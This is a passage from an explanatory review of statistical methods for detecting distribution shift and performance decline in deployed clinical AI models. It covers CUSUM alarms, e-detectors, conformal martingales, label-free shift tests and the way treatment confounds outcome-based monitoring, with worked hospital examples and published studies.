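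An average can also hide early false alarms. A detector that raised a false alarm on its first day half the time, and otherwise ran for two years before raising one, would have an ARL of about a year. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, therefore recommend also guaranteeing that the probability of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m/ARL. For the ward, with an ARL of a year, the probability of a false alarm in the first month would be at most about 8%.

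A hospital might prefer a detector that will probably never raise a false alarm. This is a much stronger requirement, because any detector with a finite ARL is certain to raise one eventually. Some detectors meet it, but their threshold effectively rises with time, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

### Repeating an ordinary test

A hospital might instead run a standard significance test every day and raise an alarm whenever the p-value, the probability of data at least this extreme if nothing has changed, falls below 5%. That 5% is the false alarm rate for a single test. If the hospital tests each day's patients separately, it should expect a false alarm every 20 days on average, or about 18 a year, with a 79% chance of at least one in the first 30 days.

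False alarms still accumulate when each test uses all the data collected so far, but more slowly than when it uses only the latest day's, because successive tests share most of their data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated school trials of a treatment with no effect and tested each trial's results 100 times as its groups grew from 10 to 1,000 pupils each. In 37.6% of the trials, at least one test was significant at the 5% level. If the testing never ended, the figure would reach 100%, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments.

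Statisticians call this practice peeking, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) uses it to motivate methods that remain valid however often someone checks the data. In the school simulation, such methods gave false positives in about 2% of trials. They were less likely to detect a real effect than a single test at the end, as is usual for methods that allow stopping at any time.

### Running many monitors

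A hospital rarely has just one monitor. If it uses five models, each with ten monitors covering different inputs, error measures and patient groups, it has 50 monitors. If each monitor raises one false alarm a year, the hospital gets about one a week. Correlation between the monitors doesn't change the total, though the alarms may then come in clusters.

The simplest remedy is to make each monitor stricter. For the hospital to have one false alarm a year, each monitor's ARL must be 50 years. By the formula, this adds log(50)/0.0444, or 88 patients, to the delay in detecting a doubling of the error rate. That is less than a day if the monitor covers all 100 patients a day, but nine days if it covers a subgroup with ten patients a day. Monitoring many small subgroups slows detection mainly because each one supplies so little data.

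Other methods control the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of reported changes that are false. Dolin and colleagues recommend controlling it when a hospital monitors many features, subgroups and measures at once. But Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that this conflicts with a finite ARL. If no stream has changed and the user stops at the first alarm, every reported change is false, so the false discovery rate is 100%. A longer ARL delays that alarm but doesn't lower the rate. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that under strict control, thresholds keep rising and a late change can take very long to detect.

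Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise called error over patience, which is the error rate divided by the expected duration of monitoring. If a hospital keeps this ratio below one in 1,000 per day, for example, the false discovery rate is at most 10% for any stopping rule that runs for 100 days or less on average. The same limit ensures an average run length (ARL) of at least 1,000 days. One of their methods also lowers the threshold for each stream when several show signs of change, so it can detect a hospital-wide problem sooner.

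### How many alarms are real

Even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if harmful shifts are rare. Suppose that a harmful shift is present in 2% of a hospital's monthly checks, and that the monitor raises an alarm in 80% of those checks and in 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 checks:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful shift | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No harmful shift | 98 | 882 | 980 |
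| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is real is 16/114, or 14%. Reducing the false-positive rate to 1% would raise it to 62%, while increasing the sensitivity to 100% would raise it only to 17%.

Surveillance for disease outbreaks has the same problem. *Assessing 3 Outbreak Detection Algorithms in an Electronic Syndromic Surveillance System* reports results from Peruvian naval sites between 2009 and 2011. At one site, the algorithms had an average sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 97.4%, yet only 20% of the alarms were real, because the site had one outbreak in three years and a false-positive rate of 2.6% over about 155 weeks produces four false alarms.

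For a detector that runs continuously, the proportion of alarms that are real depends on how often harmful shifts occur relative to false alarms. If the ward has one harmful shift every five years and one false alarm a year, at most one alarm in six is real. With an ARL of five years, the proportion rises to half. By the formula, this longer ARL would delay detection of a doubled error rate by only 36 more patients, but would delay detection of a rise to 12% by about 770 more, or nearly eight days. A long ARL is therefore a good choice if the ward mainly fears large shifts, particularly as reviewers may stop taking frequent alarms seriously.

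England's hospital mortality surveillance system shows how a strict threshold can limit false alarms on a large scale. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* reports that it runs CUSUM charts for 122 diagnoses and procedures at around 135 hospital trusts, or over 16,000 combinations. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as a 0.1% probability of a false alarm over 12 months. If every chart were active and the risk adjustment were right, chance alone would produce about 16 alerts a year. The system generated 860 in nine and a half years, or about 90 a year, so chance probably explains only a minority of them.

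Cecil and colleagues also examined 154 alerts that the regulator asked trusts to investigate. In 69% of cases the trusts found care that could be improved, and in 25% they thought that failings might have affected patients' outcomes. Coding problems alone explained another 14%. The study did not compare these trusts with trusts that had received no alert, and a close reading of almost any hospital's notes might find something to improve, so 69% is a generous estimate of how many alerts were useful.

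The investigations also show that a real statistical change is not necessarily harmful. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* makes the same point about a maternity unit where 27 babies had low Apgar scores, which measure a newborn's condition, in a year when about 17 were expected. It recommends checking that the data are accurate before looking for other causes.

### Guarantees when the normal rate is uncertain

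The calculations so far assume that the ward knows its normal error rate, but even a small mistake in that rate can make false alarms much more frequent. If the true rate is 11% rather than 10%, the CUSUM with a threshold of 6.9 raises a false alarm roughly every 11,000 patients instead of every 37,000.

Testing by betting gives a guarantee that requires less knowledge. A hypothetical gambler starts with £1 and bets on every patient that the model's prediction will be wrong. An error doubles the gambler's money, and a correct prediction multiplies it by 8/9. At an error rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the bet is fair. At any lower rate, the gambler loses on average. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the error rate has risen above 10%. If the rate has not risen above 10%, the probability that the gambler ever reaches £100 is at most 1%, by Ville's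 inequality.

The gambler's wealth is an **e-process**, a quantity that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 under normal conditions, whatever rule someone uses to decide when to stop. Peeking therefore does no harm, and *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) emphasises that users can stop at any time and for any reason. The guarantee also holds if the error rate varies from patient to patient, as long as it never exceeds 10%, so the hospital needs to know only an upper limit on the normal rate.

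A single gambler is slow to detect a late change, as is a plain sum of CUSUM scores, because the gambler has lost almost everything during the normal days before it. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo solve this in *E-detectors* (2022) by staking a new £1 with each observation. Summing the wealth from all the stakes gives a version of Shiryaev–Roberts, and taking the largest gives a version of CUSUM. The bets can be likelihood ratios, as on the ward, but any e-process works.

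Both versions are **e-detectors**. While nothing has changed, the expected value of an e-detector when someone stops it is at most the expected number of observations so far. This limits how often false alarms occur. If the detector raises an alarm only once it holds at least £1,000, the average wait for a false alarm must be at least 1,000 patients, because on average it can't hold more than the total staked, at £1 per patient. Unlike the formula for the delay, this guarantee holds exactly, not only for long run lengths.

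Shin and colleagues illustrate the method with the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average margin was at most −1 before the change. With a threshold of 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons, the detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. A hospital could apply the same method to the squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, since it always lies between 0 and 1.

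As with the ordinary CUSUM, the true ARL of the CUSUM version may be far above the target, in which case it detects shifts later than it needs to. If the hospital can't calculate a tighter threshold, Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts version. It adds up the positive amounts, while the CUSUM version takes only the largest, so with the same threshold it never raises the alarm later than the CUSUM version.

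### Betting on ranks

When a hospital can't set even an upper limit in advance, it can use **conformal test martingales**, which require only that the order of the observations carries no information before the change. This property, called exchangeability, holds for independent draws from any single distribution.

*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) gives each observation a score, such as the actual outcome minus the predicted one, and ranks it among all the scores so far. The rank divided by the number of observations, with ties broken at random, is a conformal p-value. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The method bets that they will cluster near one end. If the new patients' outcomes are unusually bad compared with the predictions, their scores will keep ranking near the top and the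 bets will win.

Vovk and colleagues tested this by training models to predict the quality of white wines and then switching to red wines. The median delay before an alarm depended heavily on the model and the score. The Shiryaev–Roberts version needed 51 red wines with a neural network and the signed prediction error, but 562 with a support vector model and the absolute error. The fastest score, which needed 27, was based only on the distance from each wine to the most similar one in the training data, not on quality. It detects covariate shift, which might not have made the predictions any worse.

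These methods can become less sensitive after a shift because they rank each observation among all earlier ones, which gradually come to include the new data. In some of the wine tests, the evidence stopped growing once enough red wines had accumulated. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that, in the worst cases, the standard method's delay grows with the square root of the ARL rather than its logarithm. If the aim is to avoid ever raising a false alarm, the delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change, so a model that has worked well for five years could take five times as long to flag as one that has worked for a year.

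Their own version restarts the betting at every observation and learns from the data which score to use. For late changes and long average run lengths (ARL), its delay approaches log(ARL)/D, the shortest possible even when both distributions are known. In a simpler simulation with a fixed score, restarting alone made detection about 350 times faster for the changes that occurred latest. The optimality result is asymptotic, so it isn't guaranteed for a hospital with a few hundred past cases. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) also deals with unknown distributions before and after the change. Weighted conformal martingales can tolerate mild shifts.

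### When nobody knows what to look for

With clinical notes or images, a hospital also has to decide what to measure, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a trade-off between sensitivity and breadth. A monitor that checks one property, such as how often notes mention medication, quickly detects a change in that property but may miss other changes. A monitor that measures how much notes differ overall from past notes covers more kinds of change but detects each more slowly.

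Zhou and colleagues let the monitor change what it looks for as data arrive. Before each new observation, it estimates when a change might have happened and trains a classifier to distinguish the data before that point from the data after it. The classifier's output, f, is the monitor's current bet about what has changed. The new observation then determines the return:

r = f(new observation) − average of f over the calibration set

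The calibration set is a fixed sample from before the change. If f is 0.8 for a new note and averages 0.5 over the calibration notes, the return is 0.3. The monitor stakes half its wealth, so its wealth grows by 15%. It accumulates evidence using the Shiryaev–Roberts rule and raises an alarm when the evidence reaches the usual threshold.

The bet is fair only if the average over the calibration set equals the true average before the change, and a finite sample can only approximate that. Zhou and colleagues call the result an asymptotic e-detector because they prove the ARL guarantee only as the calibration set grows without limit. In their simulations, the true ARL exceeded the target in nearly every setting. The clearest exception combined a calibration set of ten with a target of 10,000. They used sets of 30 in their experiments. The monitor must also choose f without using the calibration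 set, or the comparison would no longer be fair.

Zhou and colleagues built three adaptive monitors. One uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text or image. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, which reduces the embeddings to a few features. The third has a language model propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review mentions a restaurant's atmosphere, and answer them for each observation. An ensemble averages the evidence from the embeddings and the questions. They compared these with fixed monitors on three datasets, one of which they used for two shifts.

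| Data | Change | Fastest monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Share mentioning atmosphere rises from 52% to 88% | Questions, then ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Share with yellow bills rises from 17% to 64% | Ensemble, then questions |
| Bird photographs | Share with white crowns rises from 30% to 95% | Ensemble, then questions |
| Clinical notes drafted by AI | Supplier updates the drafting model | Ensemble and embeddings |

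The adaptive monitors generally detected changes faster than the fixed ones at the same target ARL. On the restaurant reviews, the adaptive monitor that used questions was only slightly slower than one given the direction of the change in advance. A fixed monitor based on a written description of the right topic was surprisingly slow, which suggests that even a correct guess about the change may not help much if the measure captures it badly. On the yellow-billed birds, however, such a fixed monitor did about as well as the adaptive one that used embeddings.

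The clinical notes came from the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, where AI scribes draft notes that clinicians then edit. Each observation was the set of edits between the draft and the signed note. The supplier updated the model on 25 February 2026 and disclosed little about what changed. Zhou and colleagues built their test streams from 300 notes written in the 60 days before the update and 190 written in the 60 days after. Embeddings probably did well here because the update changed the whole structure of the drafts rather than one or two features.

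The questions were slower but gave the staff more information to act on. Most of the questions the monitor selected were about unnecessary content. On average, the share of notes for which the answer was yes fell from 79% to 60%, so clinicians had less to cut. Rheumatologists also reported better-structured notes and more precise information about medication.

The results for clinical corrections are less reassuring. The average share of yes answers to questions about wrong or missing clinical content rose from 56% to 61%. In one stream, clinicians corrected inaccurate details such as medication orders in 74% of notes, up from 54%. But the share of yes answers fell from 59% to 43% for a question about whether the draft itself had missing or incorrect treatment details. The new drafts may have contained more errors of some kinds, or clinicians with less to delete may have had more time to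 correct the rest. The monitor detected a change in editing, but someone would have to read the notes to find out whether the update was an improvement.

The test was also easier than real monitoring because Zhou and colleagues knew when the update had happened. They studied one update in one department, and they checked the false-alarm rate on unchanged streams of reviews and bird photographs but not of clinical notes. Their thresholds were also low. A target of one false alarm per 300 notes, within the range they tested, would mean one every two or three months at the rate these notes accumulated. The language model that answers the questions must also stay the same. Suppliers sometimes replace models without notice, and the monitor could then raise an alarm because its own measurements had changed.

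## Can a harmful shift be recognised before outcomes are known?

A harmful shift can sometimes be recognised before outcomes are known, but only if it also changes the inputs. Suppose two hospitals use the same model to predict death within 30 days, and their patients have identical inputs. Hospital A still matches the training records. At Hospital B, a common infection has become resistant to the usual antibiotic, and patients with any given inputs are now twice as likely to die.

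| Predicted risk | Patients at each hospital | Deaths at A | Deaths at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 80 |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 120 |

The model's outputs depend only on its inputs, so they are identical at the two hospitals as well. Any test that uses only inputs and outputs therefore has the same chance of raising an alarm at both, however many patients it includes and whatever statistical method it uses. If it has an 80% chance of detecting the change at B, it also has an 80% chance of a false alarm at A.

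*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) states the general rule that if P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not, no function of X alone can detect the shift. In the paper's simulation of such a change, none of the monitoring measures moved, which was certain in advance because they were calculated from unchanged inputs. The rule also covers measures of a model's confidence. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) suggests monitoring confidence, the entropy (spread) of the predicted probabilities and the frequency of each prediction when labels are missing. All three would be the same at A and B.

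The limit applies only to the variables the test examines. In the earlier example, the drug that halved everyone's risk was not an input to the model, but a monitor that also covered prescriptions would have detected its arrival. Many real changes in P(Y|X) also change the inputs to some extent. Resistant infections, for example, might raise temperatures or prompt doctors to order more tests. An alarm would then reflect the size of the change in the inputs, which may have little to do with the number of extra deaths.

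### Comparing two samples

Most methods that work without labels compare a sample of old inputs with a sample of new ones. A popular measure of the difference is the **maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD). It uses a kernel k, a function that gives two patients a similarity of 1 if their inputs are identical and close to 0 if they are very different. For m old patients x and n new patients x′, the estimate is

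MMD² = [1/(m² − m)] Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) k(x_i, x_j) + [1/(n² − n)] Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) k(x′_i, x′_j) − [2/(mn)] Σ_i Σ_j k(x_i, x′_j)

The first term is the average similarity among the old patients, and the second is the average similarity among the new ones. The third is twice the average similarity between an old patient and a new one. If both samples come from the same distribution, the terms should roughly cancel.

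Suppose two old patients have values of 1 and 2 on some blood test, and two new patients have values of 3 and 4. A common kernel measures the similarity between two patients as exp(−distance²/σ), where σ is the median distance between patients, here 1.5. The similarity is 0.51 within each pair and averages 0.16 between the pairs. MMD² is the sum of the two within-pair similarities minus twice the between-pair average, or about 0.70. A permutation test checks whether this is unusual by shuffling the patients between the two groups and recalculating. Four patients can form two pairs in only three ways, and the other two give −0.63 and −0.07. The real grouping gives the highest value, but this would happen one time in three by chance, so four patients are far too few to show a shift.

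Kernel tests lose power when there are many variables, and an image has thousands of pixels. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways to reduce each image to a few numbers before testing. One way is to use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. The test uses the compressed version.

Another is **black-box shift detection**, which Lipton and colleagues had introduced for label shift. It compares the deployed model's outputs on old and new patients. A model that flags 90% of pneumonia patients and 10% of everyone else will flag 10.8% of all patients when the prevalence is 1%, and 14% when it is 5%, so a change in prevalence can be detected from the outputs. But a model that flags half of each group will flag 50% of patients at any prevalence. The method therefore requires the model's confusion matrix, which gives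 the frequency of each output for each true class, to be invertible. If the shift is not a label shift, the inputs may change without changing the distribution of outputs.

Rabanser and colleagues tested these methods on photographs and handwritten digits that they had altered with noise, rotations, missing classes and other changes. Black-box detection did best overall, even when the shift was not a label shift. It compared each of the model's output probabilities separately, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. At a 5% significance level, it detected 19% of shifts with 10 new images, 47% with 100, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. MMD worked best with features from an untrained autoencoder, detecting 61% of shifts with 1,000 images. These figures are averages over large and small shifts, and the small ones were much harder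 to detect.

### Chest radiographs during COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to 239,235 chest radiographs from 78,542 patients. The images came from a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, and date from January 2016 to December 2020. A neural network predicted 14 findings, such as pneumonia, and a language-processing tool extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. The tests applied MMD to an autoencoder's 512 features, the network's 14 outputs, or both together.

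The first COVID-19 wave changed the images in ways obvious to radiologists. Cloudy areas in both lungs became common, and fewer patients with other conditions came to hospital. Kore and colleagues repeatedly compared 500 recent images with 500 from an earlier period, leaving a gap of 30 days between the periods. The model's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, barely changed. The combined test detected the start and end of the wave, but late. The windows probably explain part of the delay, because early in a wave most of the past month's images predate it.

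Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for data drift. In this case, it seems that an alarm about the images would also have been a poor guide to how well the model ranked patients. But individual findings may have changed despite the stable average. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site in another experiment, average scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings varied more. The automated labels may also have become less accurate during the pandemic.

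They then simulated shifts by replacing between 5% and 50% of the new sample with patients from one group. With 500 images in each sample, the combined test never detected an increase in male patients. With 4,000, it detected the increase once 40% of the sample had been replaced with men. If half the original patients were men, this replacement would raise their share to 70%. A hospital that takes 100 chest radiographs a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000. Labels take 30 days on the hypothetical ward, so the first outcomes would arrive before the alarm.

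Sensitivity also varied between groups for reasons that Kore and colleagues could not explain. Replacing 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for an alarm, but it took 30% for patients over 65. Rarity alone does not explain these differences. The younger group made up only 6% of patients, but inpatients were the most common class, and shifts towards them were easier to detect than shifts towards outpatients.

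Testing the inputs can be useful even when a hospital has labels. Suppose a model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital checks it each month on 90 men and 10 women, its original patient mix. The expected error rate in the sample is 9.2%. If the hospital's patient mix reverses, the true error rate rises to 18.8%, but the expected rate in the sample stays at 9.2%. Kore and colleagues recommend drift detection partly to show when such a sample is out of date.

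### Retinal images and a trial run in the NHS

*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) uses 130,486 retinal images to simulate shifts. The model in the study graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. It detected between 50% and 79% of the cases serious enough for referral, depending on the patients' ethnic group. A change in the mix of patients could therefore make it miss more cases even if P(Y|X), the probability of each grade given the image, stayed the same. Checking for unusual images wouldn't reveal such a change, because every new image would resemble some earlier ones.

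The best of three detectors trained a second neural network to distinguish old images from new ones, then tested whether that network did better than chance on images it hadn't been trained on. With 500 images for training and 500 for testing, it always detected a shift to lower-quality images or to patients with other diseases. A shift to patients of one sex was much harder to detect. No other detector found it, and this one needed 30,000 training images to reach a detection rate of 0.79. That shift would have done little harm, because the model's sensitivity and specificity for referable disease were the same for men and women. The shifts tested were also extreme, since the new sample often consisted entirely of one group.

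A monitoring service would have to run such checks continuously. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated one in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, using 898 past chest radiographs from one NHS trust and 564 from another. In this federated system, each trust processes its own images and shares only summary results. The system monitored the images, the outputs of two commercial AI products and how often human readers agreed with those products.

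At the first trust, the system flagged 78 images as outliers, most of which had real problems such as poor positioning. But the researchers set the threshold from the same images, using a method that would flag a little under 10% of almost any collection. The number of outliers is therefore not evidence of drift. Risk-adjusted CUSUM charts of the products' outputs gave only four signals, such as one product reporting a mediastinal mass more often than expected. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, with no correction for the number of charts, so some or all of the signals may be false alarms.

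The second trust has no results for images or outputs because the platform deleted the raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted it. The modelled rate at which its four readers agreed with the AI rose from about 70% to 83% over ten sessions. Without true diagnoses, Luis and colleagues could not tell whether the readers had learned when to trust the AI or had become less careful. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform. The simulation shows that such a system can run on hospital data, but not that it can recognise a harmful shift.

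### Why a detected shift may be harmless

With enough data, a two-sample test will detect even differences that have no effect on predictions. Rabanser and colleagues found one in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that researchers had assumed was split at random. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly more to the right than those in the test set. The difference was statistically conclusive, but the classifier still performed well.

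Medical images give a similar result. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) examined a tumour classifier at two outside sites. The images at both sites differed greatly from the original ones, but the classifier became substantially worse at only one site. A detector can even flag a harmless shift more often than a harmful one. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), an input-drift detector flagged 43% of data windows from one harmless shift but only 13% from another shift that had severely degraded the model.

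The cause of a change in the inputs also affects how much harm it does. If recorded haemoglobin levels fall, patients may be more anaemic, or a faulty interface may be corrupting the values. A model might handle the anaemic patients correctly but would treat the corrupted values as real. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces both kinds of change on old labelled data to estimate current performance and the benefit of repairing the fault. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates. The method still depends on old labels being a good guide to current outcomes.

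Whether a shift counts as harmful also depends on which measure the hospital uses. In Koch and colleagues' data, the model was less accurate for patients with other diseases than for those without (90% against 94%), but its sensitivity to referable retinopathy was higher (0.82 against 0.58). A shift towards patients with other diseases would therefore look harmful if the hospital monitored accuracy, even though the model would miss a smaller share of referable cases.

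### Tracking risk against a tolerance

The most direct test for harm uses labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, raise an alarm only when there is strong evidence that the model's risk, meaning its average loss, has risen by more than a chosen tolerance ε. The loss can be the error rate or the squared difference between predicted risk and outcome. The procedure has three steps:

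1. Calculate an upper confidence bound U on the risk from labelled validation data.
2. As new labels arrive, keep updating a lower confidence bound L on the average risk since deployment. This bound must remain valid however often someone checks it.
3. Raise an alarm if L > U + ε.

The method makes no assumption about how errors depend on inputs, so it can detect the change at Hospital B. It requires only independent observations and a loss with a known maximum. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit.

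This makes detection slower. On the ward, the normal error rate is 10%. With a margin of 2.5 percentage points for uncertainty in the validation data and a tolerance of 5 points, L must exceed 17.5%. If the error rate were 20% from the first day, L would take over 1,000 labelled patients, or more than ten days of labels, to pass that threshold.

A late change takes much longer to detect, because L refers to the average since deployment. If the error rate doubled from 10% to 20% after one year, the average would need another year to reach 15%, even without any allowance for uncertainty. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test with each observation, as CUSUM in effect does. This guarantees only a minimum average run length.

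They also tested a digit classifier on distorted images. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did little harm to its performance, but shifting or otherwise transforming their position consistently harmed it. People would probably find this distortion the least troublesome, so someone who judged the alarm by looking at the images could easily have dismissed it and taken the others more seriously.

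*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) extends this test using prediction-powered inference, which combines many machine-generated labels with a few true ones. The extended test still requires some true labels, but fewer than the original.

### Estimating the errors

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the true errors with estimates. A second model, trained on labelled data, predicts the first model's error from the inputs. The estimates can be poor, as long as they tend to be higher for large errors than for small ones. The method uses labelled data to choose a cut-off, then monitors the share of new cases with estimated errors above it.

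For example, suppose the first model makes large errors on 12% of validation patients. The second model flags 11% of patients, 9% correctly and 2% wrongly. Later it flags 20%. If wrong flags still account for no more than 2% of patients, the first model must be making large errors on at least 18%, twice the 9% that the second model originally flagged correctly. The method raises an alarm if the rise is too large to be due to chance.

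The crucial assumption is that the proportion of all new patients flagged despite a small error does not exceed the proportion in the validation data. A new scanner could violate this assumption by making images look difficult even though the model still reads them correctly. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in their experiments, but a hospital without labels can't check whether the assumption holds. Even if it does, it limits only false alarms. At Hospital B, the second model would flag the same share of patients as at Hospital A, so the doubled death rate would go unnoticed.

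In simulated shifts on four datasets, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The harder test used US census data. Models were trained in one state in 2014 to predict who earned over $50,000, then applied to other states and years. The method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts in this test, though 2% of its alarms were false. Any increase in error counted as harmful, so many of the missed shifts may have been small. Still, a method like this is better at confirming a harmful shift than at ruling one out.

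### Disagreement between models

Another way to estimate harm is to compare the predictions that several models make for new patients when all of them fit the training data equally well. If the models disagree, at least some of their predictions must be wrong.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces a test called Detectron, which is based on this idea. Detectron trains new classifiers to agree with the labels in the training data and to disagree with the deployed model on the new patients. Agreement takes priority. With 20 new patients, each disagreement has a weight of 1/21 and each agreement on a training record has a weight of 1, so disagreeing on all 20 patients counts for less than agreeing on one training record. If the new patients resemble the old ones, the classifiers can't disagree much without losing accuracy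 on the training data. Detectron repeats the training with samples of old patients and raises an alarm if disagreement on the new sample is unusually high by comparison.

The method can detect a shift using data from very few patients. With ten images of lymph-node tissue from new hospitals, it detected the shift 97% of the time at a 5% false-positive rate, while the best competing method detected it 42% of the time. On heart-disease records, a version that measures entropy detected the shift in 45% of samples of 10 patients, 88% of samples of 20 and all samples of 50.

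Ginsberg and colleagues assume that P(Y|X) is fixed. Their theorem shows only that excess disagreement implies a covariate shift, not that the model makes more errors. The evidence linking disagreement to errors is empirical, since on photographs the classifiers tended to disagree first about images that the deployed model had misclassified. But the shifts in the main comparison were all known to reduce performance, so the comparison doesn't show whether Detectron ignores harmless shifts. Detectron can also miss harmful shifts, depending on the type of model it uses.

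In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) present D3M, a method meant to detect harmful shifts without raising alarms for harmless ones. It doesn't need the training records after deployment, which helps with privacy. D3M learns a probability distribution over the final layer of the neural network and uses it to sample many alternative sets of predictions for each batch of patients. It records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the deployed model, and raises an alarm if this exceeds, say, 95% of the rates recorded in the same way for batches known to be normal. The researchers prove that D3M detects harmful shifts and resists harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the shift and the true labels that make disagreement a reliable sign of error. In experiments that included predicting deaths among hospital patients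 within 14 days, they report low false-positive rates for harmless shifts.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) applies the idea to models pre-trained for use on many different tables of data. The method briefly adjusts such a model to disagree with its original predictions on new cases while preserving them on a reference set. If the new cases are sufficiently different, the two goals should interfere less, so the model stays more accurate on the reference set. The paper reports that this signal grows with the harm a shift causes rather than with the shift's size. Its proof requires a particular relationship between the two goals during the adjustment, which the paper checks by measuring it on deployed models.

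All these methods can miss a change that affects every model in the same way. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes this weakness for comparisons between models in general. At Hospital B, classifiers trained on the old records would all predict about 30% mortality in the high-risk group, so their predictions would match even while 60% of the group died.

### Using a few labels

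A hospital can sometimes get a few labels quickly, for instance by asking a radiologist to reread some images. Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking the deployed model on the cases that a classifier most confidently identifies as new. In their experiments, this approximated the model's accuracy on the new data with labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the cases.

This choice is efficient when the inputs have changed, but it doesn't help when they haven't, because no case looks new. A random sample works in both cases. If a model's error rate is normally 10%, a radiologist who reads 200 random images should find about 20 errors, with a standard deviation of about 4. If the rate has doubled, the radiologist should find about 40, whether or not the images look different. But if the label is death within 30 days, as at Hospital B, nobody can obtain it early.

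## Why can a working model look broken, and a failing one look sound?

Outcomes are a fair test of a prediction only if the prediction did not change them. In hospitals it often does, because staff treat the patients whom the model puts at high risk. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of deterioration under standard care. Staff give these patients extra treatment, which prevents 24 of the 40 expected events. The recorded rate is then 16%, so a correct model appears badly calibrated.

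Chance can't explain the gap. If the risk were still 40%, the number of events would have a standard deviation of about 5, so 16 is almost five standard deviations below the expected number. A risk-adjusted CUSUM designed to detect a halving of the odds would pass a threshold of 5 after about 45 of these patients.

The ranking of patients appears to get worse too. Suppose the ward has another 900 patients whose predicted risk of 5% is correct and who receive no extra treatment. Treating the flagged patients then lowers the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.59. The new drug in the earlier example barely changed the AUROC because everyone received it, but here only flagged patients receive the treatment. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng and colleagues note that the more effective such a model is, the faster its performance will appear to degrade.

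Statisticians call this effect of predictions on outcomes performativity, or confounding by treatment. Ansari and colleagues argued in *NEJM AI* in 2025 that it can lead hospitals to update or withdraw models that are working. Suppose the ward gives the extra treatment to anyone with a predicted risk above 20%. If the ward recalibrates the model to predict 16% for these patients, they no longer qualify, and the treatment no longer prevents the 24 events. The model then appears to underestimate the risk, and another recalibration would raise the prediction back to 40%. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem. Once a score drives treatment, it affects the outcome, so a new score fitted to those outcomes is miscalibrated when it replaces the old one.

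The decision to treat depends on the risk under standard care, here 40%, but the records contain only the rate under the care patients received.

### Recovering the risk without treatment

Ansari and colleagues consider three remedies: withholding the model's output for some patients, using surrogate outcomes, and modelling the clinician's intervention.

According to Feng and colleagues, the best remedy statistically is to withhold the model's output for a random subset of patients, whom staff then treat as they would without the model. In the example, a flagged patient's risk is 40% without an alert, instead of 16%. To estimate the event rate with a standard error of five percentage points, the hospital has to withhold alerts for 96 flagged patients, and about 23 of them will have an event that treatment could have prevented. If it withholds one alert in ten, it has to wait for 960 flagged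 patients to reach that number.

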